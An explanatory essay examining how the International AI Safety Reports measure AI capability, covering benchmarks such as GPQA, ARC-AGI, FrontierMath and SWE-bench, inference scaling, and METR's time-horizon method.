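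The method treats equal MMLU scores as equal ability, but MMLU is a narrow test. Its questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%, and a score of 44% is much closer to guessing than to mastery. Two models with that score could differ greatly at writing or programming. At the highest scores, the chart may understate the improvement. GPT-4 and o1-mini have similar MMLU scores, but o1-mini writes out a chain of thought before it answers, which should help more on hard problems than on tests of knowledge. Memorised test questions could also make a cheap model look as good as an expensive one.

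Bengio acknowledges several limits of the chart, which he calls primarily illustrative because prices and MMLU scores both depend on how people measure them. Users cannot see the chain of thought that o1-mini writes, so they get fewer useful words per dollar than the chart suggests. Part of any price cut may come from companies accepting a smaller profit margin rather than from better technology. With only two models at each level, the rate of decline depends heavily on which pair he chose. A 25-fold difference is too large for these problems to account for, so the fall in prices is well supported, though its exact speed is not.

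### The charts in the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report replaces the long-run chart with one that runs from April 2023 to November 2025. It uses data from Epoch AI to plot the scores of leading systems on four tests, which are MATH, GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). Bengio had used a similar design in his Chair's note on o3 for June 2023 to December 2024. Two other charts on capability in the 2026 edition show how a single model improves when it can use more computation on each question, and track the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete.

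The new design removes some of the old chart's weaknesses. It includes only general-purpose systems, and it shows plain scores, which do not depend on which people researchers happened to test. The human comparison is now in the text, where Bengio and colleagues write that leading systems perform at or above the level of human experts on a growing range of standardised evaluations. The earlier questions about baselines also apply to that claim, but the chart no longer has a line that makes the human baseline look more exact than it is.

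The new chart also gives a different impression of speed. The old one shows AI taking decades to reach the human line on early tests and only a few years on newer ones, so progress seems to be accelerating. The new one covers only 31 months, so readers see steep climbs but can't judge whether AI is improving faster now than it was in 2015. The climbs also depend on which tests were selected. Scores on the four in the chart had room to rise, while a test that was nearly solved in 2023 would have given a flat line.

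The MATH curves in the two charts may cover different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* includes only the 1,324 hardest of the 5,000 test problems. If the 2026 chart uses those results, its curve excludes the easier problems that raise a weak model's average. In 2021, the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved up to 15% of the easiest problems but less than 7% overall. A curve for the hardest problems therefore starts lower and climbs more steeply towards the same ceiling. The six students' scores would not be a fair baseline for that curve, because their 20 problems came from all levels of difficulty.

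Stanford HAI has kept a long-run chart but uses a different scale. It divides each year's best AI score by the human score, so 105% means that AI scored 5% higher than the human baseline. The calculation doesn't use the first AI score, so readers can see that AI started close to human level on some tests and far below it on others. The chart also includes tests on which AI was still behind people in 2025, such as operating a computer.

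The choice of human baseline matters just as much. o1's MATH score is 105% of the medallist's and 237% of the doctoral student's. The axis of Stanford HAI's chart stops at 120% of the human baseline, so its MATH curve must use a baseline score of roughly 80% or more, which is close to the medallist's.

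## Tests of scientific and mathematical reasoning

By 2024, most of the tests in the long-run chart revealed little about the newest models. The report's account of AI changed most because of a few harder tests of science and mathematics, on which scores rose from poor to expert level in little more than a year. These results appear in the key findings of the 2025 Report, are the subject of the note its Chair added after the writing had ended, and take up much of the capability section of the First Key Update.

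### GPQA Diamond and the comparison with PhDs

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists. Bengio describes them as questions that people without PhD-level expertise in the field cannot answer correctly even with internet access. Guessing scores about 25%, as on MMLU.

The 2025 Report charts the rise with Epoch AI's results for three models. The raw scores understate how large the change was, because part of every score comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives:

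*k* = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

| Model | Date | Score | Share known, after correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% | 32% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70% | 60% |

The raw score roughly doubled in 15 months, while the corrected share rose more than fivefold. The correction is approximate, because models can often rule out an option or two, but it shows why 33% is a much weaker result than it sounds.

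Bengio describes the 70% score as "matching experts with a PhD in the area of each question". These experts answered questions in their own field and also got about 70% right, so one model did about as well as a group of specialists who each stuck to their own subject. That is impressive because hardly anyone could do as well as the whole group across three sciences. But with 198 questions, chance alone can move a score by about six percentage points either way, so we can't tell from these scores whether the model was slightly better or slightly worse than the experts. Answering multiple-choice questions is also a small part of what people learn during a doctorate.

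The model and human scores in the comparison come from different sources. Epoch AI ran the tests behind the chart, but the main text cites OpenAI, which makes o1, for the statement that o1 reached expert level. Epoch AI later compared the GPQA results that developers published between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs, and found that most agreed closely and that systematic overstatement was rare. This gives some reassurance about the model scores, but the check did not cover the human scores.

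In the key findings, Bengio writes that advances in tests of scientific reasoning and programming had produced new evidence on biological attacks, and had led one major AI company to raise its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The executive summary gives a more direct reason for the company's decision. In experiments on planning the production of biological weapons, an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. Those experiments are much better evidence of that danger than a multiple-choice science test, but the key findings don't mention them.

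### Inference scaling

Bengio attributes part of o1-preview's jump on GPQA to the long chain of thought it writes before answering, in which it can break a problem down and try different approaches. The full o1 model scored high enough on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, to qualify for the next round, the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The AIME has 15 problems, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right.

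Inference is the stage at which a trained model produces answers, and *inference scaling* means letting it use more computation on each one. Developers can have the model write a longer chain of thought, or have it attempt the problem many times and then select one answer, such as the most common.

The 2025 Report cites two studies of how much this helps. Both found that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the computation used:

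score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computation)

Here *a* is the score at one unit of computation and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds as many points as going from 10 to 100, so steady gains require exponentially more computation. Bengio points out that training computation shows a similar pattern.

A simple model of repeated attempts might explain this pattern. If the system can recognise a correct answer when it produces one, it will need one or two tries to solve a question that it gets right half the time, and about a thousand to solve one that it gets right once in a thousand attempts. If a test has roughly equal numbers of questions with success rates of one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the system solve about the same number of additional questions. The pattern must end eventually, because no score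 can exceed 100% and the system will never solve some questions however often it tries.

Extra computation is also wasted on questions that are already easy for the model. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested o3, OpenAI's next model after o1, at two computation settings. On tasks that o3 could solve at both settings, it consistently used more text at the higher one to reach the same answers.

Inference scaling makes it harder to say what a model can do, because its performance depends on how much someone is willing to spend. The 2026 Report illustrates this with the model s1, whose scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond rise substantially as it gets more computation per question. A safety test on a small budget may therefore miss abilities that a customer with a larger budget can bring out. ARC Prize argues that developers should always report costs alongside scores, because "naked accuracy scores are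 marketing, not science".

### The Chair's note on o3

OpenAI presented its results for o3 on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after the 2025 Report's closing date. The results covered programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio writes in the note that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests. He also admits that he was wrong about one key test of abstract reasoning, on which o3 had made a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". His admission shows that the people assessing AI, including the person in charge of the assessment, can be wrong about its near future.

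The tests in the note's chart include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning), the 2024 AIME and SWE-bench. The chart plots models by release date, except for o3, which it plots by announcement date because nobody outside OpenAI could yet use it freely. In the caption, Bengio says that some recent models, including o3, benefited from better scaffolding and more computation per question. The rise at the right-hand edge of the chart therefore partly reflects higher spending.

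Bengio's two main conclusions are that progress may stay fast or even accelerate, and that inference scaling may help overcome earlier limitations. Inference scaling generally makes models more expensive to use, but he notes that researchers were already bringing the costs down, and cites R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

He is much more careful about practical consequences, noting that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. He was right not to go further, because the evidence consisted of test results for an unreleased model, most of them from the company that made it.

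### What ARC Prize tested

The abstract reasoning test in Bengio's admission is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles manageable, but language models did badly on them for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

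ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it had tested o3 on 100 non-public tasks. At OpenAI's direction, it used two sample sizes. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. The higher score was the first by an AI above the test's nominal human baseline.

These two results fit the logarithmic pattern, although two points cannot confirm it. The score rose by 11.8 points for a 172-fold increase in computation, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the cheaper run cost a total of $2,680 and the larger one $456,000. Each extra task solved therefore cost nearly $40,000, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. These costs are uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper by the test's makers, put the same two runs at about $200 and $20,000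 per task, while the current figures are $26 and $4,560.

The breakthrough was real, but high scores on the test were not new. ARC Prize noted that a large combination of low-compute programs from a public competition could already score 81% on its private tasks, and the main text of the 2025 Report had listed ARC among the reasoning tests on which systems built with language models did well. What was new was such a score from a language model of this kind. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the test's public training tasks, which Bengio's note does not mention. This was legitimate, because those tasks exist for training and the scored tasks were different. But the model had practised the format, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with.

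ARC Prize praised o3 but warned that passing the test did not amount to artificial general intelligence, and noted that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. It predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a harder successor test even with a large computing budget, while a smart person could still score above 95% without training.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it was a different model. According to ARC Prize, in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the public version used less computation, could process images, had been tuned for chat and other products, and had not trained directly on ARC-AGI tasks. ARC Prize then tested it on the same kind of tasks:

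| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on the original ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Public release, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| Public release, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |
| Public release, April 2025 | High | No valid score |

At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those, or about 30, right. Its true score could therefore be anywhere from about 30%, if it would have failed all the other tasks, to about 93%, if it would have solved them. ARC Prize suspected that the answered tasks were the easier ones and left the result off its leaderboard.

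Nobody outside OpenAI can say which change caused the drop, because so many things changed between the two versions. Bengio's note was accurate about the model that ARC Prize tested in December, but OpenAI never released that model to the public. Readers who used the chart to judge the o3 in ChatGPT would have overestimated it considerably. Still, 53% was about ten times GPT-4o's score from the year before, so the retest weakens the claim about o3 more than the claim about the pace of progress.

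### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Before o3, the best models solved about 2% of them. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the launch that o3 had solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computation per problem. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%.

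An article on the BusinessGhana website explained that this doesn't mean OpenAI lied. The company's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI used more computation and may have used better scaffolding. The tests also used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. The 25% is best read as what a very expensive version of o3 could achieve on one set of problems.

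A second dispute concerned who had seen the problems. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the company's role. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI then confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still being finalised, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Many contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

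Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that OpenAI would not train on the material, and OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o1 or o3. Nobody has produced evidence that it did. But when Bengio plotted the score, outsiders could not check this, because the only independent safeguard was not ready. His note does not mention that OpenAI owned the problems, and readers could not learn this from the report's asterisks either.

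The dispute over o3's score in December 2024 now matters less for judging the overall trend, because other models passed OpenAI's highest claim within a year. Epoch AI reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025.

### Olympiad medals

In the Chair's note, reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before answering, had seemed new. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that these models had become "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily.

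The First Key Update attributes many of the largest recent gains to training done after the initial stage. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This works best when a computer can easily check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. That is probably one reason scores rose so quickly on tests of these subjects, and progress may not be as fast in work where quality is harder to judge.

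The update reports results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six "under competition-like conditions", enough for a gold medal. None solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard, but with systems that relied on specialised proof-checking software.

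An olympiad provides stronger evidence than most benchmarks because its problems are new each year, so a model is much less likely to have seen them in training, and because a proof is much harder to guess than a multiple-choice answer. But "competition-like" is vague. Neither the First Key Update nor the corresponding passage of the 2026 Report states how much computation the companies used, and the o3 results show how much that can matter. Six problems are also a very small sample, and one more failure would have turned a gold into a silver.

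The 2026 Report slightly overstates the result. Its summary of developments accurately says that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on IMO questions. Its capabilities chapter says they perform at gold-medal level "in mathematics competitions", but cites only one contest as evidence. The chapter also reports that leading models score over 80% on GPQA, well above the 70% that had matched PhD holders a year earlier.

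Bengio and colleagues interpret these scores more cautiously. In their table of current abilities, they report that most experts agree AI can solve "well-posed, exam-style" mathematics and science problems at graduate level, but not problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" (combining many separate steps). Bengio had similarly warned in the First Key Update that mathematics benchmarks focus on problems with clear answers and established methods, while real mathematicians often work with incomplete information and several valid approaches.

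### Humanity's Last Exam

The First Key Update also describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 2,500 questions that experts in more than 100 subjects wrote to be very difficult for AI. Models released in early 2024 answered fewer than 5% correctly. By August 2025, the best models answered about 26% correctly. The chart of these scores comes from Scale AI, a company that helped create the exam, and the update marks it as an industry source.

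FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong. The Bengio update cites this analysis as the first of three references for a general remark that evaluations have "known shortcomings". Readers who don't check the reference list see the score of 26% without learning that the answer key may contain many errors.

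Errors in the answer key lower the scores of weak and strong models alike, so they cannot explain why the best score rose more than fivefold in about 18 months. They do make it hard to say how far a score of 26% is from expert level.

### Where the tests stood in late 2026

FrontierMath went from one of the hardest tests in the field to a nearly solved one in less than two years. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", reported that models had reached 94% by September 2026. On 12 September, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in "AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4" (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, which contains research-level problems. It also reported that Epoch AI now considered Tier 4 saturated. AI systems had therefore collectively solved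 every Tier 4 problem at least once, which is easier than one model solving all of them in a single run.

The mathematics evidence in the 2026 Report is badly out of date. Its claim that AI cannot solve problems that require novel insight also became false within the year, as AI systems settled several well-known open problems. Researchers have responded by setting problems that mathematicians find hard. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test named First Proof.

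*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, tests AI models on problems that nobody had solved. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, judging them by interest and difficulty. To pass, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each of the five models tested had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

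A score of 3% on the Erdős test is not comparable to the 2% that models scored on FrontierMath in 2024, because FrontierMath problems have answers known to the people who wrote them, while any score above zero on the Erdős test means that a model solved a problem no mathematician had solved. The test also has a fixed budget and a published list of problems, so readers can see how many attempts failed, which company announcements of successes usually leave out.

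ARC-AGI has followed a similar course. ARC Prize launched its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the public version of o3 scored under 3% on it. People solve 60% of the tasks on average, compared with the 95% that ARC Prize had suggested for a smart person. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

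The third version, ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the format of the first two with interactive environments. At launch, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) in "ARC-AGI-3". Eight months later, Mowshowitz quoted a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first perfect result, but that run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz (November 2026) in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". As with o3 two years earlier, the score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so a fair comparison between companies needs the same conditions for both.

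A model that is strong in mathematics does not necessarily lead in other fields. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, with separate scores for particular fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics this autumn but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Bengio's caution that nobody knew what o3's scores meant for real work still applies to much stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November the results of giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models that topped its benchmark index. This is one small research organisation's view of its own jobs, but the tasks involve the open-ended work that the Chair's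 note said was missing from the evidence.

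## Coding tests and AI agents

The report's evidence on coding is closer to paid work than its evidence on other skills, and it changed the most between editions. The 2025 Report uses contest puzzles, bug fixes and a few sets of tasks for AI agents. The main coding figure in the 2026 Report is based on how long a job takes a programmer, and agents can do some jobs that take about half an hour.

### Contest puzzles and bug fixes

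Codeforces hosts timed online contests in which people write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles, and a computer runs each program against test cases. Each puzzle contains everything the solver needs, and nobody has to read or maintain the program afterwards, so o1's 89th-percentile rank is weak evidence of how well it can work on a large existing codebase.

SWE-bench is closer to that work. It uses real problem reports from open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent gets a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that a set of automatic tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset with clearer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tasks come from large projects such as Django and include only those that were well specified and that a computer could check.

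Besides o1's 41% on real engineering tasks from GitHub, Bengio reports in 2025 that the top system's success rate on a "high-quality subset of SWE-bench" rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. Both results probably come from SWE-bench Verified, though they are described differently. If so, o1 scored lower than a system that was several months older. Scaffolding is the likely explanation, because the 45% is the score of the best combination of model and scaffolding that any team had entered, while the 41% comes from one company's test of its own model.

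The figures in the First Key Update, which come from Epoch AI, have the same problem. They show the best models solving about 40% of SWE-bench Verified in late 2024 and over 60% by mid-2025. Both this series and the earlier one show fast progress, but combining them would wrongly suggest that AI got worse at fixing bugs in the autumn of 2024.

Critics have also questioned what a high score on SWE-bench Verified means. The projects are public, so a model may have seen both the problem and its solution in training. Bengio cites an analysis in which models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. He also cites LiveCodeBench Pro, whose makers tried to minimise such contamination. Without external tools, the top reasoning model solved 53% of its medium problems and none of its hard ones. The two tests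 use different problems, so part of the gap between their scores may be due to difficulty rather than memorisation.

A further objection is that a change can pass the tests without being good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that project maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject changes from human contributors, so not all of these rejections reflect a shortfall specific to AI. Still, a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the work is done. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point in the 2026 Report, citing a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality.

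### METR's 77 tasks

SWE-bench tasks are mostly small or medium-sized repairs. METR tested agents on a wider range of 77 tasks, from exploiting simple website vulnerabilities to training machine learning models. According to Bengio, agents built on leading models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed nearly 40% of them, about the same share as people given 30 minutes per task.

The comparison does not show that agents in 2024 could do half an hour of human work. A person with 30 minutes fails almost every task that needs longer, so the human score depends largely on how many short tasks the set contains. The agents may also have solved different tasks from the people. Two groups can both score 40% even if one solves the short tasks and the other solves a mix of short and long ones.

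The same study included seven harder tasks that resembled AI research and development, such as optimising a neural network's code. o1 made some progress on two of them but completed neither.

### RE-Bench and the length of the race

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, compares agents with expert engineers on open-ended problems in AI research engineering. It also has seven tasks, probably the same seven. Engineers and agents can keep improving their solutions until time runs out, so the benchmark can show how each side's results change with the hours available.

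The 2025 Report gives two inconsistent descriptions of the outcome. According to the main text, agents performed "comparably to humans" on tasks that typically take engineers eight hours, better on shorter tasks, and worse on longer ones. According to the chart's caption, agents did better when both sides had two hours or less, and people did better when both had eight hours or more.

The caption is more plausible, because the main text treats the time limit as the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues, who later reused RE-Bench, state that all seven tasks are eight hours long, so there were no shorter tasks for agents to win. Agents and humans worked on the same problems under different time limits, and humans overtook the agents somewhere between two and eight hours.

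The mistake matters for anyone using the result. According to the main text, an agent in 2024 could do a working day's engineering about as well as an expert. The caption instead describes an agent that started faster than the expert but fell behind before the day was over. An employer could use such an agent for a quick first version, but would still want the engineer for the finished product.

Later findings from METR suggest why agents did well early on. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. They were worse at using extra time. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by o1 and found that it had given up too early in 16. In 12 of 31 failures, an older version of GPT-4 instead kept repeating an action that had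 already failed.

Seven tasks are limited evidence for a general claim, and Bengio specifies that the agents were "carefully tuned", so the results show what a skilled team could get out of the models. The experiment did show that results depended on the time spent on a task, which Codeforces and SWE-bench could not show.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the resulting chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

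The first step was to collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170:

- 66 tiny tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script
- 97 software tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours, for example fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes)
- the seven RE-Bench tasks, at eight hours each

METR then paid people to do the tasks. The testers were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. On the longer tasks, 286 of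 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

Next, each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. RE-Bench produces a continuous score, so the researchers set the pass mark at the average score human experts reached after seven to nine hours. An agent that was ahead of the experts after two hours still fails if it never reaches that mark.

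Finally, METR fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task from 10 minutes to 20 minutes counts as the same step as doubling it from 10 hours to 20 hours.

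Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.69 per doubling. Because e^0.69 is about 2, its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Halving 120 minutes twice gives 30 minutes, so the odds on a 30-minute task are 4 to 1, or an 80% success rate.

| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
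| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The same agent therefore has a two-hour horizon or a half-hour horizon, depending on the required success rate. The real gap is usually a little wider. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon about five times as long as the 80% one, within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues measured.

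If the curve in the example still held at a 99% success rate, the 99% horizon would be just over one minute. Nobody can check this with the present tasks. METR (2026) estimated that checking it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

### The threshold behind "reliably"

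The 2026 Report states that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour coding tasks, "up from under 10 minutes a year ago". The half hour is an 80% horizon, so the earlier figure must be one too. The First Key Update reports that the best 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, so the 2026 Report would have given these longer times if it had used a 50% threshold.

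The underlying result appears to be GPT-5's. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relayed METR's figures for that model of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The capability section of the 2026 Report gives matching figures of "just over two hours" and 25 minutes. The half-hour figure elsewhere in the report is either rounded from 25 minutes or a slightly later result.

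Bengio and colleagues chose the more cautious number, the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is more than four times as long. "Under 10 minutes" is also cautious. Dividing the earlier 50% horizon of 18 minutes by four to six gives an earlier 80% horizon of only 3 to 4.5 minutes, so the 80% horizon probably grew at least sixfold over the year, more than the threefold increase a reader would infer from the sentence.

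The word "reliably" is harder to defend, but "some" limits the claim. An 80% success rate across a group of tasks doesn't mean that the agent has an 80% chance on each one. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the agent does some long tasks reliably, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

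The 2026 Report's sentence would also be more accurate if "a human programmer" were changed to "a programmer who has never seen the project". METR's testers were new to each task. On a small set of METR's own software changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor half an hour would take a maintainer about two to six minutes.

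The summary omits most of these qualifications, but in the chapter itself Bengio and colleagues write that the benchmark's artificial tasks leave out "messy" features of real work, such as incomplete information and working with others. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks on 16 such factors and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

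### Wide intervals and too few long tasks

METR's estimates rose so quickly after the 2026 Report's closing date that its tasks soon became too short. On 19 December 2025, a few weeks before the report came out, METR added a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts that model's 50% horizon at about five hours, more than twice the figure in the report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

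| Model | METR published the result | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than one working day to more than a working week. METR (2026) states in a note on modelling assumptions that no task in the set is over 30 hours long, so the interval's upper end is longer than any of them. The news site tokenfeed counted only five tasks longer than 16 hours among the 228 in the expanded set that METR introduced in January. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

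The human completion times are also weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) released the expanded set, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The number of relevant tasks was already small for earlier models. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that determined the horizons of leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a result. A company could get them by luck or by training on similar tasks.

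These problems damage the individual estimates more than the trend. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons will change much less. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon. They found that horizons had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Bengio and colleagues repeat the seven-month figure in 2026 and use it for their projections to 2030, but by then recent growth was faster. The rise from 18 minutes to over two hours in one year implies a doubling about every four months. In its January release, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, down from an earlier estimate of 109.

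The shape of the fitted curve introduces another error, which directly affects the half-hour claim. METR explains that the fit is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At those limits, GPT-5's 50% horizon would fall from 137 minutes to about 89, and its 80% horizon would rise from 25 minutes to about 50. The 2026 Report may therefore have understated the length of tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time.

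In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, ask whether longer tasks are always harder for AI. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. The straight line fits well for most task lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes the estimated curve is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

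The improvement that Bengio and colleagues highlight, from under 10 minutes to about 30, lies entirely in this flat stretch. Ability did improve, but "three times as long" exaggerates the gain. The later rise to many hours is more impressive because difficulty does increase with length there. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, but they report that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead, which makes the curve's horizontal axis less reliable than it looks.

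### Coding agents in late 2026

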